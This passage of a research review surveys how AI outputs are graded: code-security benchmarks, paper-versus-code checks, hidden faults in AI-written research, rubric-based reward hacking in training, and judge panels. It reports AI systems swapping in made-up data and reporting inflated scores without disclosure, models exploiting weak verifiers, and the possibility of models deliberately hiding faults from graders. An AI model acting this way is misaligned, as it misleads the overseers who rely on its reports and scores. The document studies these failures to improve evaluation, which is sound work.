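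Warning an agent about security flaws helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told SWE-agent which type of flaw to avoid, the share of its solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they asked it to identify the likely flaws itself, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent listed about seven types of flaw per task and still often left out the relevant one.

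These benchmarks score only the code. An agent that left a flaw in place and clearly warned the user about it would get the same score as one that left the flaw and gave no warning.

### Papers that don't match their code

Existing methods for finding code comments that no longer match the code usually compare one function with one comment. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether similar mismatches can be found between whole scientific papers and their code. A reviewer may read only the paper, and automated tests only run the code, so neither would reveal that the code implements a different method from the one the paper describes.

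In one of their examples, a paper describes part of a neural network that multiplies its input by one learned number and then adds another. The code first restricts both numbers to between 0 and 1, so the multiplication can never enlarge the input or reverse its sign, and the addition can never lower it. The method in the paper allows all three. The code still runs, and nothing in the paper looks wrong.

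SciCoQA contains 92 real discrepancies, taken from problem reports on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce papers, and 543 artificial ones, made by having GPT-5 alter code. It defines a discrepancy as a meaningful difference in the method, which excludes ordinary bugs and trivial details.

The researchers gave 22 models the papers and code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. When the researchers closely examined results for 20 papers, about 95% of the discrepancies that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were real, but it found only 41% of those known to exist. They consider misses more serious than false alarms, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but is falsely reassured by a miss.

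### Hidden faults in AI-written research

AI systems can now carry out a research project from the first idea to the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for faults in the work of two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They used an invented task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't rely on remembered results.

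In one experiment, the researchers changed 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test data to wrong ones, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. In three of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100%. It had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and it didn't always disclose this in its papers. A reader who didn't know about the altered answers would have had little reason to doubt the score.

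Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which result to report. A researcher should normally choose a method using training and validation data, and use the test data only for a final check. Otherwise the test score may be high by luck. The researchers gave each system five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

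A paper based on that choice could report its test score accurately, but the score would not properly support the claim that the method works well on new data. Only a record of the other candidates would reveal the problem.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The judge received either the paper alone or the paper with the code and research logs.

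| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, paper, logs and code | False alarms, paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing measures of success | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing results by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

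When the judge saw only the paper, it flagged 47% of faulty projects and 44% of sound ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. When it saw all the material, it caught 78% of the faulty projects and raised fewer false alarms.

Part of this gain follows from how the researchers built the test. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. For example, they edited the code and logs to create cases of training on test data. If they left the paper unchanged, no judge could have found the fault by reading the paper alone. The test is still realistic, because a paper can omit the steps that make its results unreliable.

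False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where fewer projects may have a given fault. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have it. A judge with the average rates in the table would flag 78 of those, but also 270 of the 900 without it, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct.

### Giving one grader everything

An obvious remedy for unchecked links is to give one grader all the parts. Luo and colleagues' results support this, and so does an experiment on SciCoQA. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the papers and left only the code, the leading models found about half as many of the real discrepancies, a drop of 19.2 percentage points on average. (They could still find some because code often comes with a summary of the paper, and because the models may have met the paper in training.)

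But a grader that receives both parts may still not compare them thoroughly. Even the best models in SciCoQA missed more than half of the real discrepancies. They did worse as the material got longer, and a typical paper with its code comes to about 57,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Giving a grader more material also makes its verdict easier to sway.

The models had the most trouble with steps that appear in the code but not in the paper. According to *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), this is because a single model tends to take a statement from the paper and look for the matching code, which won't lead it to a step the paper never mentions.

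Their system, Dude, compares the paper and the code in both directions. One agent extracts statements from the paper and another looks for them in the code, while a second pair of agents starts from the code and checks whether the paper mentions each important step. Starting from the code causes many false alarms, because code contains many details that no paper needs to mention, so Dude filters out details that don't matter to the particular paper. For instance, storing numbers in a compressed form matters in a paper about making models smaller, but not in one about a new design for classification.

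Searching from the paper causes false alarms too. When a paper describes a step in general terms, the agent that examines the code may assume a more specific meaning and report a mismatch. Dude's agents therefore exchange messages so that a paper agent can clarify what the paper supports and a code agent can check the code again.

Liu and colleagues compared several arrangements on SciCoQA's real discrepancies, all using GPT-5.4.

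| Arrangement | Discrepancies found | Share of reports that were right | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 58.7% | 91.5% | 0.71 |
| One model, told to search in both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% | 0.75 |
| Several agents that debate | 59.8% | 93.2% | 1.28 |
| Separate paper and code agents, without Dude's messages and filters | 75.0% | 74.2% | 1.04 |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 0.76 |

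The debating agents used the most tokens but found hardly more discrepancies than the single model, so more computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Dividing the search between paper and code agents helped much more than debate, and the messages and filters prevented most of the false alarms. So specialised graders can check a link between parts if they exchange enough information about each part. With only 92 discrepancies, small differences between arrangements could be due to chance, but Dude found 20 more than the single model.

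Dude still missed 18 of the 92. Some faults also leave no evidence in the material, and Luo and colleagues warn that their judge may not detect misuse that never appears in the logs. A grader given the question, the website script and the explanation could find that the script doesn't move on after a slow response and that the explanation lacks a warning. It couldn't tell whether the user was visiting public websites or a private test server unless the question included that information.

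A better answer could state when the code is suitable, for example by telling the user to keep `verify=False` only for a test server they control. The grader could then check that condition against the code without knowing the user's situation.

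## Training against a checklist in medicine and science

A grader's mistakes matter more when developers also use its verdicts as the reward in training, because the model then learns from them. Developers often grade with rubrics when they train models to answer medical and scientific questions. These answers may need correct facts, suitable advice and clear writing, and no test suite or stored answer can check all three.

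### How a rubric becomes a reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the basic reward as a weighted sum of scores for separate criteria. Each prompt has its own rubric. The verifier gives a criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_d g_d) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d)

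Here g is the verifier's verdict on a criterion and w is the criterion's weight. A rubric can also list things to avoid, and an answer earns the weight of each such criterion by leaving that thing out. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Each criterion works as a narrow grader. One might check whether the answer lists three symptoms, and another whether it advises seeing a doctor. The verifier receives the whole answer, but each verdict covers only one criterion, and the reward depends only on those verdicts. Training can therefore go wrong if the verifier marks a criterion incorrectly or if the rubric has no criterion for something that matters.

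### Verifiers that give credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field they trained it once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one, keeping everything else the same.

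Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel for checking the verifiers and had no influence on training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields but costs much more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak ones.

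Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If a model newly earns 10 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of them, the rate is 40%. With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in medicine under the weak verifier.

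The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level. A verifier that makes random mistakes will sometimes credit a criterion it rejected before, even if the answer is no better, so some new credit would be wrong even without exploitation. The rate can also rise because the model stops improving, which leaves less genuine new credit. But the answers also got worse by other measures. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 31.6% by step 450.

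The results for the strong verifier are harder to interpret because it did about as well as the panel members when the researchers compared all the graders with human experts. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in those runs may therefore have been correct.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of failure. The most common type, at 32.9%, was crediting a compound criterion when the answer lacked one of its required elements. For example, one criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. A verifier making this mistake would pass an answer that states the rise but not the dilution. The verifiers made such mistakes even though their instructions were to pass a compound criterion only when the answer met every part.

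In another 21.1% of cases, the answer covered the right topic but did not make the required claim. In 17.9%, the verifier inferred a claim that the answer never stated, and in 16.6%, the answer made the main claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification. In several of these types of failure, the verifier did not check links between parts that the rubric requires. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same.

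A developer who can't afford a panel could use another measure from the same experiments to decide when to stop training. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns to meet the rubric, the two likelihoods move closer together. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The weak verifier's own score couldn't be used to decide when to stop, because it kept rising until almost the end of training.

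### What the rubric left out

A strong verifier doesn't help with qualities that the rubric omits. For the medical model trained with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges assessed the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. (A separate majority-vote tally that leaves out ties gives 86% and 82%.)

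The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Part of the reversal probably comes from the judges' instructions, which were to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a reasonable standard for medicine, but it counts against the kind of answer the training produced. A different prompt might have given a smaller gap.

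The rubrics help explain why the model changed this way. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was on criteria that required the answer to avoid errors or other unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

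During training, the model met more of the criteria that called for including something (from 27.6% to 42.5% by weight) but slightly fewer of the others (from 51.6% to 49.6%). Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, and therefore more wrong ones. The persuasion reward model similarly gave higher scores to replies with more claims. But answers that met more of the inclusion criteria did not have a higher *share* of wrong claims, which suggests that the errors were mostly a by-product of length.

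These links are correlations, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric to test the explanation. They also ran each training set-up only once.

### Why effort moves towards what is measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in workplaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The argument has four premises:

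1. The school values several kinds of work, here teaching basic skills and teaching pupils to think.
2. It can measure only some of them, here basic skills.
3. The kinds of work compete, so that effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly to the teacher.
4. The teacher responds to pay.

It follows that paying for test scores draws effort away from teaching pupils to think. If the test measures basic skills without error, the best pay rate is

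pay rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of one more unit on thinking. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is how much effort on thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If the teacher gives up half a unit, the best rate is 6. If the teacher gives up one and a half units, the rate is −2, so rewarding test scores does more harm than good.

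The conclusion depends on the third premise. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, the ratio is negative. At −0.5, the best pay rate rises to 14, because rewarding the measured work also increases the unmeasured work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus when a job is worthless without the unmeasured work, measured and unmeasured work draw on the same pool of effort, and the worker will do some work without a bonus. Reinforcement learning has no exact equivalent, because a model learns nothing from a constant reward. The closest options are to stop training early or to keep the model near its starting point.

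Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reached a stronger conclusion about AI systems that optimise a reward as far as possible. Their premises are:

1. People care about several qualities and always prefer more of each.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one quality means less of another.
3. The reward increases with some of the qualities and ignores the rest.
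4. The system continues until the reward is as high as it can be.

If the system settles on a final state, every ignored quality ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could still increase its reward by lowering an ignored quality a little further to raise a rewarded one.

One of their examples, a content recommendation system, shows how this can look like success at first. People care about its advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose all four start at 4, none can fall below 0, and the system is rewarded only for revenue and engagement quality, weighted equally.

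| Stage | Each rewarded quality | Each ignored quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5.8 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Reward at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare resources, so the total rises. Once those run out, it can increase the reward only by taking resources from the ignored qualities, and the total ends lower than it began.

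The loss may not be serious, since the lowest level of an ignored quality may be tolerable. The loss can be arbitrarily large only if that lowest level is low enough and, for every total value, the set of possible states with at least that value is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, compactness means that no quality can rise or fall without limit while the total value stays above a given level.

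The argument also fails if improving one quality improves the others, if the system stops early, if the reward covers every quality, or if people update the reward in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that covering every quality or updating the reward in time can lead to better results, at least in theory.

Rubric training fits these premises only loosely. Each verdict is yes or no, so an answer earns nothing extra for exceeding a criterion. The amount of text wasn't fixed either, because the medical model could write longer answers. The clearest trade-off was with conciseness, since almost anything added to meet a criterion takes more of the reader's time. The theory explains why an omitted quality is at risk but doesn't show how far it will fall.

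### Summing criteria or judging them together

Even when the rubric has a criterion for a link, the way the reward combines criteria affects how much the link is worth. Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. The rubric has three criteria of equal weight:

- The answer says that 38.5°C is a fever.
- It says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical attention.
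- It applies this to the baby in question and tells the parent to get medical help now.

A model replies that 38.5°C is a fever and that babies under three months need urgent attention for a fever, then suggests giving fluids and waiting a few days. The reply meets the first two criteria but fails the third, which is to apply the general rule to this baby. It earns two-thirds of the reward if the criteria scores are added up, but none if all three criteria must be met.

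The two rules also reward improvement differently. Suppose the model meets each of the first two criteria 90% of the time and the third 30% of the time, independently. Under a sum, raising any of these by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the expected reward. When all three must hold, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243. Raising the third criterion, the link, to 40% then adds 0.081, three times the 0.027 gained by raising the first, the fact about fever, to 100%.

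*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested whether combining criteria differently helps in practice. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics, with three runs for most methods, and gave it two scores. "Coverage" is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each example. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states clearly that someone needs emergency care. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both.

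The ProRubric method uses a model to sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that match the phases of medical care. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
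| Sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and a single overall score did as well as ProRubric. The benefit therefore seems to come from judging criteria together, and the strict rule in the fever example may not be necessary.

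Strict grouping can also leave the model with little to learn from. When the researchers merged the whole rubric into one all-or-nothing item, about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers had the same reward for every answer. Training compares the answers within a set, so the model learns nothing from a set whose answers all score the same.

Before training, the researchers had also edited the original model's answers to see how each reward would change. Under the sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points and deleting the key advice lowered it by the same amount. This drop is far smaller than the total loss in the fever example, perhaps because many of the original answers already failed the group containing the key advice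 and had no credit to lose.

These results don't rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics omit important qualities. The September researchers added one fixed criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness under the sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping achieved, and using the criterion with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1. The improvement is unsurprising because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, but it shows that adding a neglected quality to the rubric can help.

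On a separate set of criteria used for all fields, summing lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In writing, the rewarded and unrewarded qualities may support each other. In science, grouping the unchanged criteria recovered only 2.6 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

No version of rubric reinforcement learning in the table restored the original model's appropriateness. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did better. A rubric picked each example as the best of six candidates, and training on these examples raised appropriateness to 66.3 while matching ProRubric's coverage. However, a larger model, Qwen3-8B, lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science after fine-tuning. Even so, the medical result suggests that a rubric can be safe for selecting examples once and still cause harm when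 a model trains against it for hundreds of steps.

### Changing the rubric during or before training

In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues left out a random part of each rubric at every training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Every answer in a group is scored against the same reduced rubric, so the comparison remains fair.

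The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. They tested the models on difficult HealthBench prompts and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics. The table gives the stronger judge's peak scores, then its average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and field | Highest, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% dropout | Late average, 50% dropout |
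|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

Dropout improved the late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it mostly slowed the decline. All the late averages were below the highest score without dropout, so a developer who could tell when scores had peaked would do better to train without dropout and stop there. With 60% dropout, the late medical average for Qwen3-8B fell to 27.7, slightly below the result without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

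The medical gains are also uncertain because the researchers ran nearly every set-up only once. When they repeated the 50% dropout run for Qwen3-4B in medicine, the late average was 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The science gains for Qwen3-8B are larger and less likely to be due to chance.

Dropping similar criteria together may work better. If two criteria test the same thing and the method drops each independently half the time, both disappear only 25% of the time, compared with 50% if it drops them as a block. In the researchers' comparisons, blocks improved late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the largest gain came from the Qwen3-4B medical set-up that varied so much between runs.

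Neither kind of dropout can add a missing criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to look for missing criteria before training. One model writes answers that earn full marks despite a serious defect, and another revises the rubric to catch the defect. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer passes the original rubric, which checks only the capital. The revised rubric also checks the location.

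The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained on the revised rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric methods. The same process could in principle add criteria for links between parts of an answer, but only if both the model that looks for defects and the judge that confirms them can recognise a broken link.

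### Deliberate concealment

None of these training results requires intent on the model's part. Longer answers with more items earned higher rewards, so training made them more common. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model didn't receive the rubric during training. Deliberately concealing a fault would require knowing or guessing where the graders are weak.

*Rubric Armor* provides some evidence that models can do this when told to. Its attacking model is given the rubric and told to find defects that the rubric misses. When the researchers still had the model write answers but no longer told it to defeat the rubric, the accuracy of the revised rubrics fell from 77.1% to 72.8%. The deliberate search evidently found weaknesses that ordinary answers didn't reveal. But the experiment didn't measure how often a model would hide faults without being told to.

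The training studies can't answer that question either, because they measured scores and text, not what the models were trying to do. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on rubrics added material that seemed aimed at the verifier, but selection alone could have produced it. The AI Scientist v2's undisclosed changes to its data are also ambiguous, since a system can omit a step from a paper without trying to hide it.

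The distinction matters when developers replace a grader. A fault that training has selected should remain in the model's answers until further training removes it, so a better grader could catch it. A model that places faults deliberately could move them as soon as it learned about the new grader.

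## Whether more judges or more specialised judges help

A developer who doesn't trust one grader can add more, train a separate grader for each domain, or have the grader pass difficult cases to a person. Researchers have tested all three, but almost always on outputs that fall within a single domain.

### How many votes nine judges are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on natural language inference, where a judge decides whether one short text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given "Donations rose from £40,000 to £50,000" and "More people donated", the right label would be "neutral". Kohli used 1,000 pairs, each already labelled by 100 people, and treated the most common human label as correct.

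The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were each wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on fewer than one pair in 1,000. They were all wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%.

A formula from survey statistics turns this overlap into a number of effective votes. Score each judge 1 on a pair it gets wrong and 0 on a pair it gets right. Suppose these scores have the same variance σ² for every judge and the same correlation φ for every pair of judges. The average score of k judges then has a variance of

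σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average score of n independent judges has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the real panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As the correlation φ between nine judges rises from 0 to 1, the number of independent votes they are worth falls from nine to one. The average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so its nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Doubling the panel to 18 similar judges would raise this only to 2.35, and adding more could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

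Kohli repeated the test on two other inference datasets and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. The last column below shows the estimated accuracy of a majority vote if each judge kept its own pattern of errors but made those errors independently of the other judges.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority, if errors were independent |
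|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time, but a developer needs labelled data to identify that judge. The average judge in the main test was right on only 67.5% of pairs, so a panel is still better than a judge picked at random.

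Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors much more independent. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by a standard statistical estimate of its error pattern, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

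### From sentence pairs to hybrid outputs

Natural language inference is relevant to the problem of unchecked links, because checking whether the charity's sentence about neighbours follows from its donations figure is an inference task. But Kohli's judges received only the two texts and an instruction to classify the relation between them. A judge grading the newsletter would first have to notice that the two sentences are related.

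Many of the 1,000 pairs were also ambiguous. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of them, so some of the judges' "errors" were readings that a minority of annotators shared. Ambiguity can't be the main cause of the overlap, because the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes on those 179 pairs, and RewardBench has definite right answers. Still, Kohli tested only classification and preference tasks, and notes that correlations may differ for open-ended writing or code review.

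So the result applies to hybrid outputs only by inference, and the correlation there could be higher or lower. Models with different strengths might notice different faults in a long answer that mixes law, arithmetic and prose, but they might also all skip the same link between those parts. Judges who share a rubric are an extreme case because, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out, an evaluator can't apply a criterion that its rubric leaves out. If nine judges follow the same rubric strictly and make no other errors, they all pass the same faulty answers. Their errors then have a correlation of 1, and the panel provides no more information than a single judge.

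### Choosing judges for what they add

Instead of adding judges indiscriminately, a developer can measure what each one contributes to the panel. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, start with a set of labelled examples and a pool of candidate judges. They use the current panel's verdicts to predict the labels, then check how much the prediction improves when they add another judge:

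value of a new judge = squared error of the current panel − squared error with the new judge added

The method drops a judge that adds nothing (a "copy"), uses one that helps on all kinds of cases (a "complement") to grade everything, and uses one that helps mainly on one kind of case (a "specialist") only for that kind. It stops selecting judges when no remaining judge adds more than a set amount.

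Zhu and colleagues tested this on several kinds of task, with five to seven candidate judges for each. The pools for maths reasoning and code also included an automatic checker.

| Test | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Judges called per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of maths reasoning | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| Code that may only fit the public tests | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 1.7 |
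| Safety of responses | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
| Following instructions (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Everyday chat preferences | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |

A small panel was at least as accurate as the full one in all five, but the "all judges" column combines verdicts in a simple way. On LLMBar, a better, trained combination of all seven judges had a squared error of 0.180, slightly lower than the selected panel's 0.188. On RewardBench, the best combination of all the judges had about 31% less squared error than the selected judges. Selecting judges therefore often helps mainly by lowering cost rather than by improving verdicts.

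*Calibrate, Don’t Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that discarding all but the most accurate judges can backfire when the aim is a well-calibrated probability instead of a single verdict. A judge that is often wrong in a predictable way is still informative if there are labelled examples from which to learn the pattern. Exact copies of a judge, however, add no information. When Zhu and colleagues added four copies of one judge to the LLMBar pool, the squared error of a method that weights judges by their estimated reliability rose from 0.206 to 0.286, because the duplicated votes counted too much. Their own method ignored the copies.

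The evidence for specialists is weaker. The specialist routes that Zhu and colleagues highlight on LLMBar each appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data. A stricter stopping rule cut the average number of judges on LLMBar from 3.5 to 2.0 and raised accuracy to 74.4%, so some of the extra calls had been lowering accuracy. The routing also relied on LLMBar's own labels, which separate ordinary pairs of answers from several kinds designed to mislead judges, and answers outside the benchmark don't come with such labels.

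For hybrid outputs, the routing has the same limitation as Meta's mixture of judges, which gives each prompt one category. It treats each example as one kind of case and sends it to the specialists for that kind, plus the judges that grade everything. A grader for broken links would have to be one of the judges that grade everything, and the method would select it only if the labelled examples included enough broken links to show that it helps.

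Whether a judge should reason explicitly before deciding can depend on the domain. *Reasoning Is Not Free* found that judges that do so are substantially more accurate on maths and code, but gain little on simpler evaluations and sometimes do worse. The library letter contains both a division calculation and persuasive prose, so neither a reasoning judge nor a non-reasoning one clearly suits all of it.

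### Specialised judges and shared judges

Training a separate judge for each domain leaves each judge with less training data. *Share the Judge, Learn the Deferral* (July 2026) reports that splitting the data among eight specialised judges lowered accuracy by 10.05 points.

A likely reason is that judges in every field need many of the same skills. Detecting that an answer contradicts itself or ignores half of the question takes similar skills in law and in medicine. If a developer splits 8,000 labelled verdicts evenly among eight judges, each judge learns those skills from 1,000 examples instead of 8,000.

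Narrowly trained judges also generalise poorly. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that fine-tuned judges could surpass GPT-4 on test sets from their own domain but generalised less well, because they worked as classifiers for one task. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* found that every fine-tuned judge it tested lost some performance on questions that weren't in its training data. A hybrid output is likely to fall outside the training data of a judge trained on one of its parts.

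Specialising a judge after broad training partly avoids this problem. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a general judge, then adapts it to a new domain with 200 to 500 labelled samples, changing only a small number of extra parameters so that it keeps its general ability. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) trains a family of judges on 2.5 million examples from many tasks and domains, then trains one of them further on code. That judge outperformed gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by 65% at evaluating the quality of test cases.

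Narrow specialisation makes most sense when the work never changes. *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often run evaluations on the same few test sets for years, and so it specialises a judge to one test set. Developers can't count on that repetition when a judge handles users' requests.

### When to pass a case on

*Share the Judge, Learn the Deferral* found that learning when to defer worked better than splitting the judge. Learning to defer raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.40%.

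Training models to defer predates LLM judges. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) describes a model that either decides a case or passes it to an outside decision-maker, and trains it to improve the output of the whole system, not just its own predictions. This matters because the decision-maker also makes mistakes. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of tax questions and 90% of contract questions, while the available reviewer is right on 75% and 99%. A judge that defers when it is least sure would send the reviewer the tax questions and make the system worse. It should send the contract questions instead, even though it is more accurate on those than on tax questions.

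Specialisation may suit deferral better than judgement because the two tasks require different knowledge. To judge a contract, a model needs a lot of knowledge, much of it shared with other domains. To decide whether to defer, it needs an estimate of how often it and the reviewer are right on that kind of case. That estimate differs between domains, and a small number of labelled cases may be enough to make it. This explanation is an inference from how the two tasks differ, and the accuracy figures alone don't establish it.

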